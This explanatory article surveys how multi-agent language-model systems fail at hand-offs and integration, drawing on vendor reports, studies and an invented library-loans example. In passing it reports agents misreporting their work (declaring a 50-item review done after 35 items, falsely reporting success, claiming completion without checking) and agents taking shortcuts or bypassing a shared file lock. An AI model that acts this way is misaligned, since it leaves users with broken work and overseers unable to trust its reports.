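# Hand-off and integration failures when one language model delegates work to others

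## How work is split among agents and put back together

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task done. In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, delegates most of the job to other agents, called subagents. It splits the task into parts, starts subagents to do them, and combines what they send back. Subagents may run on the same model as the orchestrator, but they have a different context, which is the text available to a model when it produces its next output. The orchestrator's context holds the user's request and everything that has happened since, while a subagent's context usually starts almost empty.

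A hand-off is any point where work or information passes from one agent to another. If a fact is left out of the hand-off, the receiving agent doesn't have it, and this can cause many errors. Parts made separately can also work alone but fail when combined, which is called an integration failure.

### Why split a task at all

Leaving the whole job with one agent avoids all of this, and *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends starting that way. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well.

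The main reason to split work anyway is that models get worse well before their context windows fill. The windows themselves are rarely too small now. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for most of the newer models, and even 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models on three search benchmarks and found that, with a lot of text in context, the models gave up or offered unsure wrong answers long before they ran out of space. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes similar failures in long coding sessions, where a model handles 35 of the 50 items in a security review and reports the job done, or a "don't do X" instruction is lost when the software summarizes the conversation to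 save room. A subagent can read forty files and send back a paragraph, so that only the paragraph is added to the orchestrator's context.

It isn't settled, though, that context length causes the decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents on chains of 2 to 32 dependent steps, with the context left alone, padded, or compressed. Each doubling of the chain cut the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the context left alone, 0.40 with padding (no real difference), and 0.69 with compression. This suggests that the decline comes from the number of dependent steps, and that compressing the context makes it worse. If this holds more widely, a subagent helps when it takes over a whole run of steps from the orchestrator, and a short summary is not a benefit in itself.

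Anthropic recommends running agents in parallel mainly to cover more ground, with speed as a possible extra benefit. Independent subtasks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, rather than the sum of them all. But Anthropic also reports that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, and often take longer overall because of the extra computation.

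Anthropic finds that Claude tends to prefer its own results when judging them, which is a good reason to have a different agent check the work. The checker also needs very little context, only the finished program and a list of its requirements, so little can be lost in the hand-off. The main risk is that the checker will run only one or two tests and report success when they pass.

### The five steps of delegation

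Anthropic advises dividing a task by context rather than by type of work. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, since it already has everything the tests depend on. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by treating each step of a run as a point in a graph. An arrow connects an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the history would lower the expected value of the later action by more than a set threshold. An arrow is a bridge if removing it splits the graph into two separate pieces. Dividing the task at a bridge leaves only one link between the two agents, while dividing it where steps are densely connected may mean a dozen things have to be passed across, any of which can be lost. The full graph exists only once the run is over, so an orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be.

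Dividing the work well can greatly improve results. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a 2026 paper on when multi-agent systems help, cites a comparison in which a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task from 57.0 to 96.5, while six automated multi-agent frameworks failed the same task.

Next the orchestrator writes the briefs, which are the instructions each subagent starts from. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building kit, the orchestrator passes only the brief to the subagent. The subagent also gets its own standing instructions, its tools and, normally, the project's notes file, but not the conversation with the user or the results of the orchestrator's tool calls. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Some systems let the orchestrator attach more to the brief. The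 system described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which turns mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, can include a list of statements already known to be false, so that subagents don't waste time on them.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect AI agents to have a problem already seen in aviation and medicine, where experienced people misjudge what their juniors know and so make requests that are too short. Their argument in *Intelligent AI Delegation* is an untested analogy, but it's easy to see how an orchestrator that has the user's whole request could write a brief that makes sense only to a reader of that request.

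The subagents then work in separate contexts, so one subagent's decisions don't automatically appear in another's context. Some harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and starts subagents) let them exchange messages. They also often share a folder of files, which creates other risks. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Subagents* recommends parallel agents for reading and advises more care when several write code at once.

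When a subagent finishes, it sends back a return report. In Anthropic's kit, the orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, not the files it opened or the dead ends it tried. This filtering is the purpose of the arrangement, but it also creates a second point where information can be lost, because the subagent has to judge what the orchestrator will need without having seen the rest of the job.

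Last, the orchestrator merges the parts and checks the result. Most of the earlier mistakes become visible at this step if the orchestrator runs the merged output.

### Fixed workflows and dynamic delegation

Either a person or a model can decide how to divide the work. In a fixed workflow, a developer sets the roles and their order in advance, for example a planner, then a programmer, then a tester. In dynamic delegation, the orchestrator decides during the run whether to start subagents, when, how many, and with what briefs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a shift among the leading coding agents from fixed workflows to dynamic delegation, and the current versions of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code all have some form of it.

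Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes an intermediate case, in which the model writes a script to divide up the specific task. Once the run starts, this script controls what runs next as ordinary code, and it stores the results in its variables instead of in the orchestrator's context.

A bad division of work in a fixed workflow is a design error that recurs every time, so a developer can find it and fix it once. A dynamic orchestrator divides the work anew on every run, and it can also fail by splitting a task that it should have left whole. Li and colleagues note that earlier failure studies mostly covered single agents or fixed workflows, so the failure counts in those studies don't necessarily apply to the products people use now.

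Developers of dynamic systems try to prevent bad divisions of work with standing instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 paper, reproduces one set, which tells the orchestrator to keep subtasks self-contained, not to duplicate work it has delegated, and to give each coding subtask a separate set of files to change.

### An invented example: the library-loans program

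In a made-up case, a librarian asks a coding agent for a program that records loans and, each morning, lists the overdue books with a fine for each day late. The library is closed on Sundays, so no book may be due on a Sunday, and Sundays don't count towards fines. Readers over 75 pay no fines.

The orchestrator plans two parts, "loans" and "overdue list and fines, with the over-75 exemption", and starts a subagent for each. The first brief specifies a file that stores each loan with its reader, title and due date, and the second specifies a list of overdue loans and a fine of ten cents a day. Both briefs mention Sundays, but neither mentions readers over 75.

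The loans subagent stores a due date as text, "2026-03-14", but the fines subagent expects the number of days since the start of 1970, which is 20,526 for that date. Each subagent also writes its own function to check whether a day is a Sunday. Each tests its part on made-up loans in its own format, and the tests pass. The fines subagent reports that its part reads the stored loans correctly. The orchestrator accepts this without running the two parts together and tells the librarian that the program is ready. The next morning, the program crashes the first time it compares text with a number. After somebody fixes that error, the program bills an 80-year-old.

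| Kind of failure | Definition | In the library program | Step where it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped subtask | No agent has the job of doing a required piece of work | Would apply if the plan itself had left out the exemption | Dividing the task |
| Duplicated subtask | Two agents do the same piece of work | Two Sunday functions | Dividing the task |
| Lost context (hand-off loss) | The sender had a needed fact and the receiver never got it | The exemption is in the plan and in neither brief | Writing the briefs |
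| Mismatched interface | Two parts disagree about something they must share, such as a field name, a data type or the form of a function | Dates as text, dates as numbers | Working in separate contexts |
| Error propagation | One agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, and the second agent builds on it | A false report of success ends up in the message to the librarian | Returning reports |

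Some of these failures differ only slightly. If the orchestrator had also left the exemption out of the plan, the same 80-year-old would get the same bill, but the failure would be a dropped subtask. Telling the two failures apart requires the trace, the full record of every message and tool call in the run, because the finished program would look the same in both cases.

A better brief would have prevented both the missing exemption and the mismatched dates, but the two problems have different causes. The orchestrator had the exemption and didn't pass it on, so giving the fines subagent the orchestrator's entire context would have fixed that problem. It wouldn't have fixed the dates, because the orchestrator had no date format to pass on. Each subagent picked its own format later, without seeing the other's choice. To prevent the mismatch, someone has to choose the format before the work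 starts.

Similar mismatches occur in real runs. In one that Li and colleagues examined, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the subagent writing the tests expected a string such as "755". The first test of the combined program, a step the librarian's orchestrator skipped, found nine failures from such disagreements, which this run's orchestrator then had to reconcile.

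The duplicated function is harmless until the library starts opening on Sundays and somebody changes only one copy.

### Why the single-agent baseline matters

A single agent given the librarian's whole request would probably have been consistent about dates, but it might well have left out the exemption, which is one short sentence in a longer request. Single agents skip requirements too, as in the security review where one agent working in one context stopped at 35 of 50 items. So a multi-agent run can fail for reasons other than the hand-off. If the split system leaves out the exemption in five runs out of ten, and a single agent leaves it out in four, delegation accounts for roughly one of those five failures.

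Finding out what difference subagents make requires a single-agent baseline, in which one agent on the same model does the whole task. Both setups need to be run more than once because agents' results vary from run to run. One of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested solved 71 of 100 short bug-fixing tasks with subagents and 71 without, but nine of the tasks were solved only with subagents and nine others only without. Looking at just one of those sets of nine could give a misleading picture of whether subagents help.

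The single-agent baseline also needs a fair amount of computing, because several agents use more than one does, and more computing often helps by itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times and have its answers combined, for instance by majority vote. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7%. Most of these systems are debates, where every agent sees the same question, so the numbers don't transfer directly to orchestrators that give agents different parts of a task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for comparisons still applies to them. Showing that splitting the work helped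 requires a single agent that was allowed at least as much computing as the multi-agent system, while showing that it didn't help requires a single agent that used no more.

Comparisons with a single-agent baseline give mixed results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require chaining several facts together, with the same limit on reasoning tokens. Across three model families, the single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs, except when the researchers had degraded its use of context far enough. Yuan and colleagues ran all their tests on one harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored 76.7%, while three general-purpose splitting methods scored between 67.5% and 71.5%. On a benchmark of everyday tasks, the single agent scored 53.6, and two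 of the same three methods beat it, with 59.9 and 65.9. The pattern was much the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the steps of the command-line tasks depend on each other too closely to be split up. If so, the lower scores there come from splitting the work and not from the model, which the researchers could not have worked out from the multi-agent scores alone.

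## What builders and bug trackers report

Companies that build multi-agent systems often publish accounts of what went wrong, mostly without a baseline to show whether splitting the work caused the failures. These accounts are good evidence that a failure happens, and often of how it happens, because the engineers watched the runs, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens because the companies rarely count successful runs. The companies also sell the systems they describe, so they are probably more likely to publish a failure once someone has fixed it.

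### Vague briefs in Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), one of the most detailed accounts, describes the Claude feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's own documents. An orchestrator plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator then starts several subagents that search in parallel. When they report back, it decides whether to start more, and finally passes the findings to a separate agent that adds the citations.

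Some early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system started 50 subagents for a simple question. Agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic had also let the orchestrator write very short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

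The phrase fits either shortage, and each subagent had to pick one without seeing what the others picked. If the orchestrator's context showed which shortage the user meant but its brief left that out, the failure was lost context. If the orchestrator had no plan for which subagent should cover what, the failure was in dividing the task. Anthropic doesn't describe the orchestrator's plan for that run, so either is possible.

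To fix this, Anthropic taught the orchestrator to include an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries in every brief. The semiconductor brief most obviously lacked boundaries. Anthropic also gave the orchestrator rules for how much effort to spend: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and perhaps more than ten subagents for complex research. These rules were meant to reduce wasted effort on simple questions, which Anthropic calls a common failure in its early versions, though it gives no count from before or after the change.

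Anthropic reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal evaluation. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10 points to about 19, or from 40 to about 76. Anthropic doesn't publish the underlying scores. Its example of a task where splitting the work helped is finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed because it searched slowly, one company at a time.

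The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, attributes this increase to splitting the task and asks whether the job is worth fifteen times the cost of doing it plainly. But single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, so the multi-agent system used only about 4 times as many as a single agent, towards the lower end of the 3 to 10 times given in Anthropic's later guide.

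Even 4 times as many tokens could explain much of the gain. Anthropic analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem, and it doesn't report giving the single agent as many tokens. The 90.2% gain is therefore good evidence that subagents are a practical way to use more tokens than one context can hold, but much weaker evidence that dividing the work helps in itself.

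Anthropic warned that the design doesn't suit every task. It said most coding tasks have fewer parts that can really run in parallel, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating with each other in real time.

### Cognition's case against parallel agents

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had published a harsher conclusion about coding a day earlier. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written by its co-founder Walden Yan in June 2025, gave an example that many people have repeated since.

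Floyd retells an example in which an orchestrator has to produce a copy of Flappy Bird, a game where the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent gets the background and the pipes, and another gets the bird. The background comes out looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. The developer then gives both subagents the full original request. This time both parts are recognizably Flappy Bird, but they're drawn in different styles because neither subagent could see what the other was making.

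This is an argument, not an experiment. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, calls Cognition's cases toy examples. The argument is still useful because the second attempt separates two causes that look alike in a broken game. More context fixes the wrong bird but can't fix the clashing styles, which are the same kind of problem as the date formats in the library program.

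Yan drew two principles from this and explained his reasoning in a jxnl.co interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). The first is to share full context between agents, including the complete traces. By the time an agent delegates, its context includes the files it has read and the questions it has asked and had answered, as well as the user's message. The second is to keep track of decisions. Almost every action involves an unstated decision, such as which style or software library to use, and two agents working at once can decide differently.

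In 2025, Yan preferred to run agents one after another, each starting with the full record of what came before. This is slower than running them in parallel, and on long jobs the record outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the record. Yan said this took considerable effort and was worth it only because the company wants to take on increasingly hard engineering tasks. Compression can also backfire, as it did in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*.

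The interview also gives an example from code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf, where a strong model wrote instructions for a change in ordinary language and a simpler model then edited the file. Users complained about botched edits. Yan thought the cause was often a detail that the strong model had left out or made too vague. So a hand-off between two models can fail even on a single edit, with no parallel work involved.

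Yan's deeper explanation was that collaborating takes a lot of intelligence. An engineer working with a colleague keeps track of what the colleague knows, has misunderstood and needs to hear. Yan thought models did this poorly in 2025 but expected them to improve.

### What Cognition changed in 2026

Ten months later, Cognition (2026) announced that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways, which Yan's follow-up article, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, describes. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of that article, use of Devin had grown about eightfold in six months even among Cognition's most conservative enterprise customers. Users had decided on their own to start running several agents, and managing the agents and reviewing their work had become the bottleneck.

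The follow-up still objects to agents that write in parallel. Under its rule, only one agent writes, while the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". They can look for bugs or give advice, but they don't edit the same code.

The clearest case is Devin Review, a separate agent that checks the pull requests (proposed code changes) that Devin writes. Cognition reports that the reviewer finds two bugs per pull request on average, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. Cognition gives no figures for false alarms or missed bugs, and doesn't compare the reviewer with Devin rereading its own work.

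More surprisingly, given the first principle of 2025, Cognition deliberately doesn't give the reviewer the coding agent's history. After hours of reading files and fixing errors, the coding agent has a context long enough to hurt its judgement. The reviewer starts with only the changes and has to work out their purpose from the code, so it can question something the coding agent took for granted, such as an insecure design the user had asked for.

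But a reviewer that is deliberately not shown the user's instructions will also raise objections that contradict them. Its findings therefore go back to Devin, which has the instructions and filters out anything that would disobey the user or expand the task. The system depends on Devin, the agent with the fuller context, making the final decision.

Cognition had less success with what it calls a "smart friend", where a small, fast model does the work and asks a larger one for help when it gets stuck. The weaker model has to recognize that it's stuck, and Cognition's own SWE-1.5, paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't good enough at this or at choosing what to ask. Passing only selected context risked leaving out what the larger model needed, so Cognition settled on having the small model send a copy of its full context and encouraging broad questions like "what should I do?". The larger model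 needed tuning too. When the small model hadn't opened an important file, the larger one would by default speculate about what the file might contain instead of telling the small model to read it and ask again. Cognition says a newer small model, SWE-1.6, does better but still falls short of what the company wants. Pairing Claude and GPT models worked better, because each could take the subtasks it was best at.

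The third arrangement is ordinary delegation. A manager Devin splits up a large job, starts child Devins and combines their results. It is less clear how the one-writer rule applies here. Floyd describes the manager as keeping all the writing to itself, but Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), the announcement of the feature, suggests using it to replace one icon library with another across a codebase. Each child makes its share of the changes and tests them before reporting back. Several agents are therefore writing at once, though on separate virtual machines and separate parts of the job, and the manager resolves any conflicts. In practice, the rule seems to be that no two agents should write to the same piece of work without someone in charge of combining it.

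Unlike an orchestrator that receives only a final message, the manager in this system can read each child's full trace and send corrections while the child is still working. Cognition still lists some communication problems as open, including how a child should report a discovery that should change its siblings' work. In the library program, that discovery would be the loans subagent's choice of date format.

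### Where the two companies agree

In June 2025 the two companies were mostly describing different work, though they seemed to contradict each other. Finding one company's board members doesn't depend on who sits on another company's board, so an orchestrator can just collect the lists, but a bird and a set of pipes in a video game have to match. Anthropic had already said that most coding was a poor fit for its design. Yan noted that Claude Code and another coding agent, OpenCode, gave subagents only reading tasks, such as finding files or checking imports, and left the decisions to the main agent.

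LangChain compared the two articles and likewise concluded that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that write. Ten agents can read a file at once without affecting each other. But when an agent writes something, it commits to a decision that other agents' work may have to fit, even if those agents don't know about it.

Subagents that only read can still fail, though. The three in the semiconductor case duplicated work because a vague brief left each of them to decide what the task was. Yan also pointed out that reading subagents can bring back contradictory findings, and the main agent then has to choose between them without the full context. Floyd's more exact test is whether an agent can finish its part without knowing what another agent decided. Yuan and colleagues formalized a similar idea with their graph of dependent steps, and Floyd's test explains the semiconductor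 case better than the distinction between reading and writing does.

Yan and Anthropic still disagreed somewhat about how much context agents should share. Yan wanted every agent to see everything. Anthropic considered separate contexts an advantage in research, because subagents that follow their own leads are less likely to get stuck on the direction of the first search. Cognition moved towards Anthropic's view by giving its reviewer an empty context.

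Anthropic's later experience with software supports Cognition's position. Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems describes an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, in which the subagents used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work itself. The guide doesn't include token counts or task details. The agents were split by role, so several handled the same feature in turn, and each hand-off lost some of the reasons behind earlier decisions.

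### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, has run hundreds of agents at once on a single project, which Cognition's rule seems to forbid. Lin describes this work in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which the company published in January 2026, and explains how the first designs failed.

Cursor first gave all the agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a lock, which lets only one agent change the file at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents did about as much work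 as two or three would have.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was sturdier, but with nobody in charge, agents avoided the difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The work went on for long periods without progress. The difficult tasks were an unusual case of dropped subtasks, because no plan had omitted them and every agent was free to pick them up.

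The third design separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and submitted the changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. Cursor had also added an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. The workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

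Cursor tested this design by having the agents build a web browser from scratch. They ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code across 1,000 files, with hundreds of workers submitting changes to the same shared branch of the code. Lin reports "minimal conflicts", which looks like strong evidence against the one-writer rule.

It depends on what counts as a conflict. Version-control software such as Git, which merges changes from many authors, flags a conflict when two of them alter the same lines. It wouldn't detect the library program's mismatched dates or its two Sunday functions. Lin doesn't say how many such problems the browser had, and the number of lines is a poor measure of how well the parts fit together. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The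 result passed the company's early automated checks, though Lin says it still needed careful review.

It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new roles. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task over long runs much better than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He also thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the model or the harness. In Fortune (2026), Cursor gave some of the credit to newer models, which can stay coherent for much longer, and some to the software that coordinates the agents. Lin doesn't describe any run in which Cursor changed only the roles.

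Anthropic used a simpler way to assign tasks when it had a team of Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Course slides from UT Austin outline the method. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment on the computer, with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote its name in a file for that task and committed the file to the project's Git history. Git rejects updates from an out-of-date copy, so an agent that claimed a task too late had to fetch the latest version, where it would find the earlier claim.

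This prevents two agents from knowingly taking the same task, but not from taking tasks that overlap. An agent that crashed could still leave its claim behind, much as Cursor's agents left locks. The separate copies keep half-finished edits apart, but the agents' choices can still conflict when they merge their work.

The slides also cover a bug that appears only when certain files are combined. The procedure uses GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference for finding which source files cause a failure. It splits the suspect files into two groups, tests each, and keeps splitting whichever group fails. That works when one file is at fault. Sometimes neither group fails alone, because two files work separately but fail together, and the procedure then has to test pairs with one file from each group. A search that tests each part separately can therefore miss an integration failure.

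### Faults in the software between agents

A subagent can also have a clear brief, do everything right and still fail because of the software around it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching the web for information that exists only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent needs a tool that can access Slack and a description that makes clear when to use it. When Anthropic had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, agents that later used the tool finished their tasks in 40% less time.

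The timing of hand-offs also caused problems. In the 2025 research system, the orchestrator waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a subagent that had misinterpreted its instructions, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other. One slow search could hold up the whole system. Letting everything run at once would remove the waiting, but Anthropic expected it to make it harder to combine results, keep shared information consistent and stop errors from spreading between subagents.

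Anthropic advises bypassing the orchestrator for some kinds of output. A subagent that has written a report or code can save it to a file and send back only a reference. Otherwise the orchestrator has to copy the material through its own context, which uses tokens and risks losing or altering something. The orchestrator still has to decide when to open the file, so the subagent's description of its contents remains a hand-off.

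Ordinary crashes and software updates can also interrupt long runs. Restarting is wasteful, so Anthropic built its system to resume from where an error occurred. Some agents would be partway through a job whenever Anthropic released an update, so it kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually to avoid breaking their work.

From the outside, faults like these are hard to distinguish from a model's mistakes. Users of the research system complained that its agents weren't "finding obvious information", and Anthropic's engineers couldn't see why. The agents might have written bad search queries or chosen poor sources, or a tool might have failed. Anthropic could diagnose such failures systematically only after it began recording full traces of live runs.

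A complaint in a bug tracker, the public or internal list where users and developers record faults, usually begins with what somebody saw go wrong. Without a trace of the run, nobody can tell whether the brief, the subagent or the software was responsible. Counting complaints doesn't give a failure rate, because the list doesn't include successful runs or faults that nobody noticed.

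## Failure labels on recorded runs from 2024 and 2025

Recording every run in full lets researchers label and count failures that nobody reported in a bug tracker. Microsoft did this in 2024 for an early orchestrator system, and a group mostly from UC Berkeley did it in 2025 for seven multi-agent systems. Both groups used language models for most of the labelling. Neither labelled runs of a single agent doing the same tasks, so their counts don't show how many of the failures came from splitting the work.

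### Microsoft's error codes for Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for tasks that involve websites and files. Its orchestrator directs a web-browsing agent, a file-reading agent, a coding agent and a terminal, which is ordinary software that runs the code. The orchestrator can't act on a web page itself. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what should happen but has to tell somebody else what to click and rely on that person's reports.

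The orchestrator keeps two written records. One contains the known facts, the facts still to find, some educated guesses and a plan. It uses the other to answer five questions before each step, including whether the team is repeating itself, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent. If the team keeps stalling, the orchestrator revises the facts and the plan, and the system clears every agent's context. Each new plan is therefore also a hand-off, in which a fact that nobody wrote down can be lost.

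The best version of the system, which used GPT-4o in most roles and o1-preview for planning and coding, completed 38% of the test tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants on which people score 92%. Fourney and colleagues had too many logs to read by hand, so they used GPT-4o to find out what was going wrong. For each task, GPT-4o condensed the log into a post-mortem with a root cause and contributing factors, then gave the post-mortem a few short labels, or codes. It had no fixed list to choose from, so the codes varied a lot at first. GPT-4o then repeatedly merged similar codes in batches until the list settled or the process reached its limit. The researchers built the list from 200 randomly chosen logs and then applied it to all the logs.

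The three most common codes describe failures that a single agent with a browser could also have. The most frequent was "persistent-inefficient-actions", where agents keep doing something that isn't working, such as repeating a failed web search without changing the query. The second was "insufficient-verification-steps", where the system declares a task complete without checking the result, and the third was "inefficient-navigation-attempts", where an agent gets lost in a website's menus.

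The code closest to hand-off failure is "ineffective-team-communication". It is fifth in the code book, which orders codes by how often they appeared in the sample logs. Some of its examples resemble the failures in the library program. An unclear division of work led two agents to look up the same order histories. The web and file agents didn't pass on their findings, and the orchestrator made decisions with incomplete information. Vague instructions led agents to misread the task and start again.

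These examples need some caution. In one, two agents open the order histories "simultaneously", which is odd because the system's orchestrator picks one agent at a time. The code book also has a code for tasks that went well, and one of its examples of an agent error is a website's weak password policy. GPT-4o wrote the post-mortems and the codes, and Fourney and colleagues don't report checking either against human labels. The ranking is probably a fair rough guide, since the most common problems are easy to see in a log, but relying on any single example would be risky.

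Fourney and colleagues also tested how much the orchestrator contributed by replacing it with a simple one that only chose which agent should speak next. Performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. The replacement removed the written records, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to other agents all at once, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from that of the other features. The same team of agents still did the work, so the test doesn't compare one agent with several. Fourney and colleagues left that comparison to future research.

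### People read 150 traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which groups 14 failure modes into three categories. The taxonomy began with people reading recorded runs.

They used grounded theory, a research method in which the categories come out of the material instead of from a hypothesis chosen in advance. Annotators broke each trace into segments, described what was happening in each, and compared every new description with the ones they already had. They stopped when further traces produced nothing new. The 150 or so traces came from five systems, with at least 30 from each:

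- ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer.
- HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code, with a planner that directs three specialized agents.
- AppWorld has a supervisor that directs agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify.
- AG2 is a general kit for building agents, used here for mathematics problems that two agents discuss.

The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and every annotator spent over 20 hours on them. If all six annotators took part and no two read the same trace, that comes to roughly 50 minutes per trace, which isn't enough to read 15,000 lines closely. At that speed, an annotator can still easily spot an agent stuck in a loop, but is much more likely to miss withheld information, because finding it requires noticing that a fact in one agent's context never reached another.

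### How well the annotators agreed

A list of failure modes isn't much use if two people reading the same trace choose different ones. Cemri and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two labellers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Correcting for chance matters a great deal for failure labels because most failure modes are absent from most runs. Two annotators who mark almost no failures will agree on nearly every label, even if they never mark the same failure.

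Three annotators labelled the same five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They then rewrote the definitions, splitting some modes, merging others and deleting a few, until they agreed about those five traces. They reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The headline figure of 0.88 is the mean of these last two rounds, which covered ten traces in total.

The 0.88 agreement score may also describe a slightly different list of failure modes. The human-labelled part of the published dataset covers 19 traces in four rounds. The list had 18 modes in the first round, 17 in the next two and 14 only in the last. If the first three are the agreement rounds, the 0.88 applies to the 17-mode version. In that case, the better evidence for the final list is a later test on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that Cemri and colleagues had held back. The annotators reached 0.79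 on those without changing any definitions, which is still good agreement.

### A language model labels the rest

Cemri and colleagues gave o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the definitions and some examples so that it could label more traces than people could read. They compared its labels with the human labels from the third round of five traces.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
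| o1 with definitions only | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| o1 with definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The accuracy of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because the kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have given about 74% agreement. Of every 100 failures that people had labelled, o1 missed about 23 (recall 0.77), and of every 100 labels that o1 gave, about 17 were ones that people hadn't given (precision 0.83).

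Five traces contain fewer than a hundred yes-or-no decisions, which is too few to show whether o1 misses every mode equally often. If it does, errors of that size wouldn't matter much for the shares. A rare mode such as withheld information might appear once in the five traces or not at all. Cemri and colleagues also found that some modes with similar symptoms tend to occur together, with correlations up to 0.63, and warn that an automatic labeller may confuse them.

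The final dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and five models. A language model labelled all of them except the 19 in the agreement study, so nearly everything known about how common the failure modes are depends on that model's labels.

### The fourteen failure modes

The table shows each mode's share of the labels in two versions of the paper. The April 2025 version covered about 200 traces, and the final version, from October 2025, covered all 1,642.

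| Category | Failure mode | What happens | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or limit in the task | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role, for example by doing another agent's job | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | Agents redo steps that were already finished | 17.1% | 15.7% |
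| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out, and an agent carries on from an earlier point | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognize when they should stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
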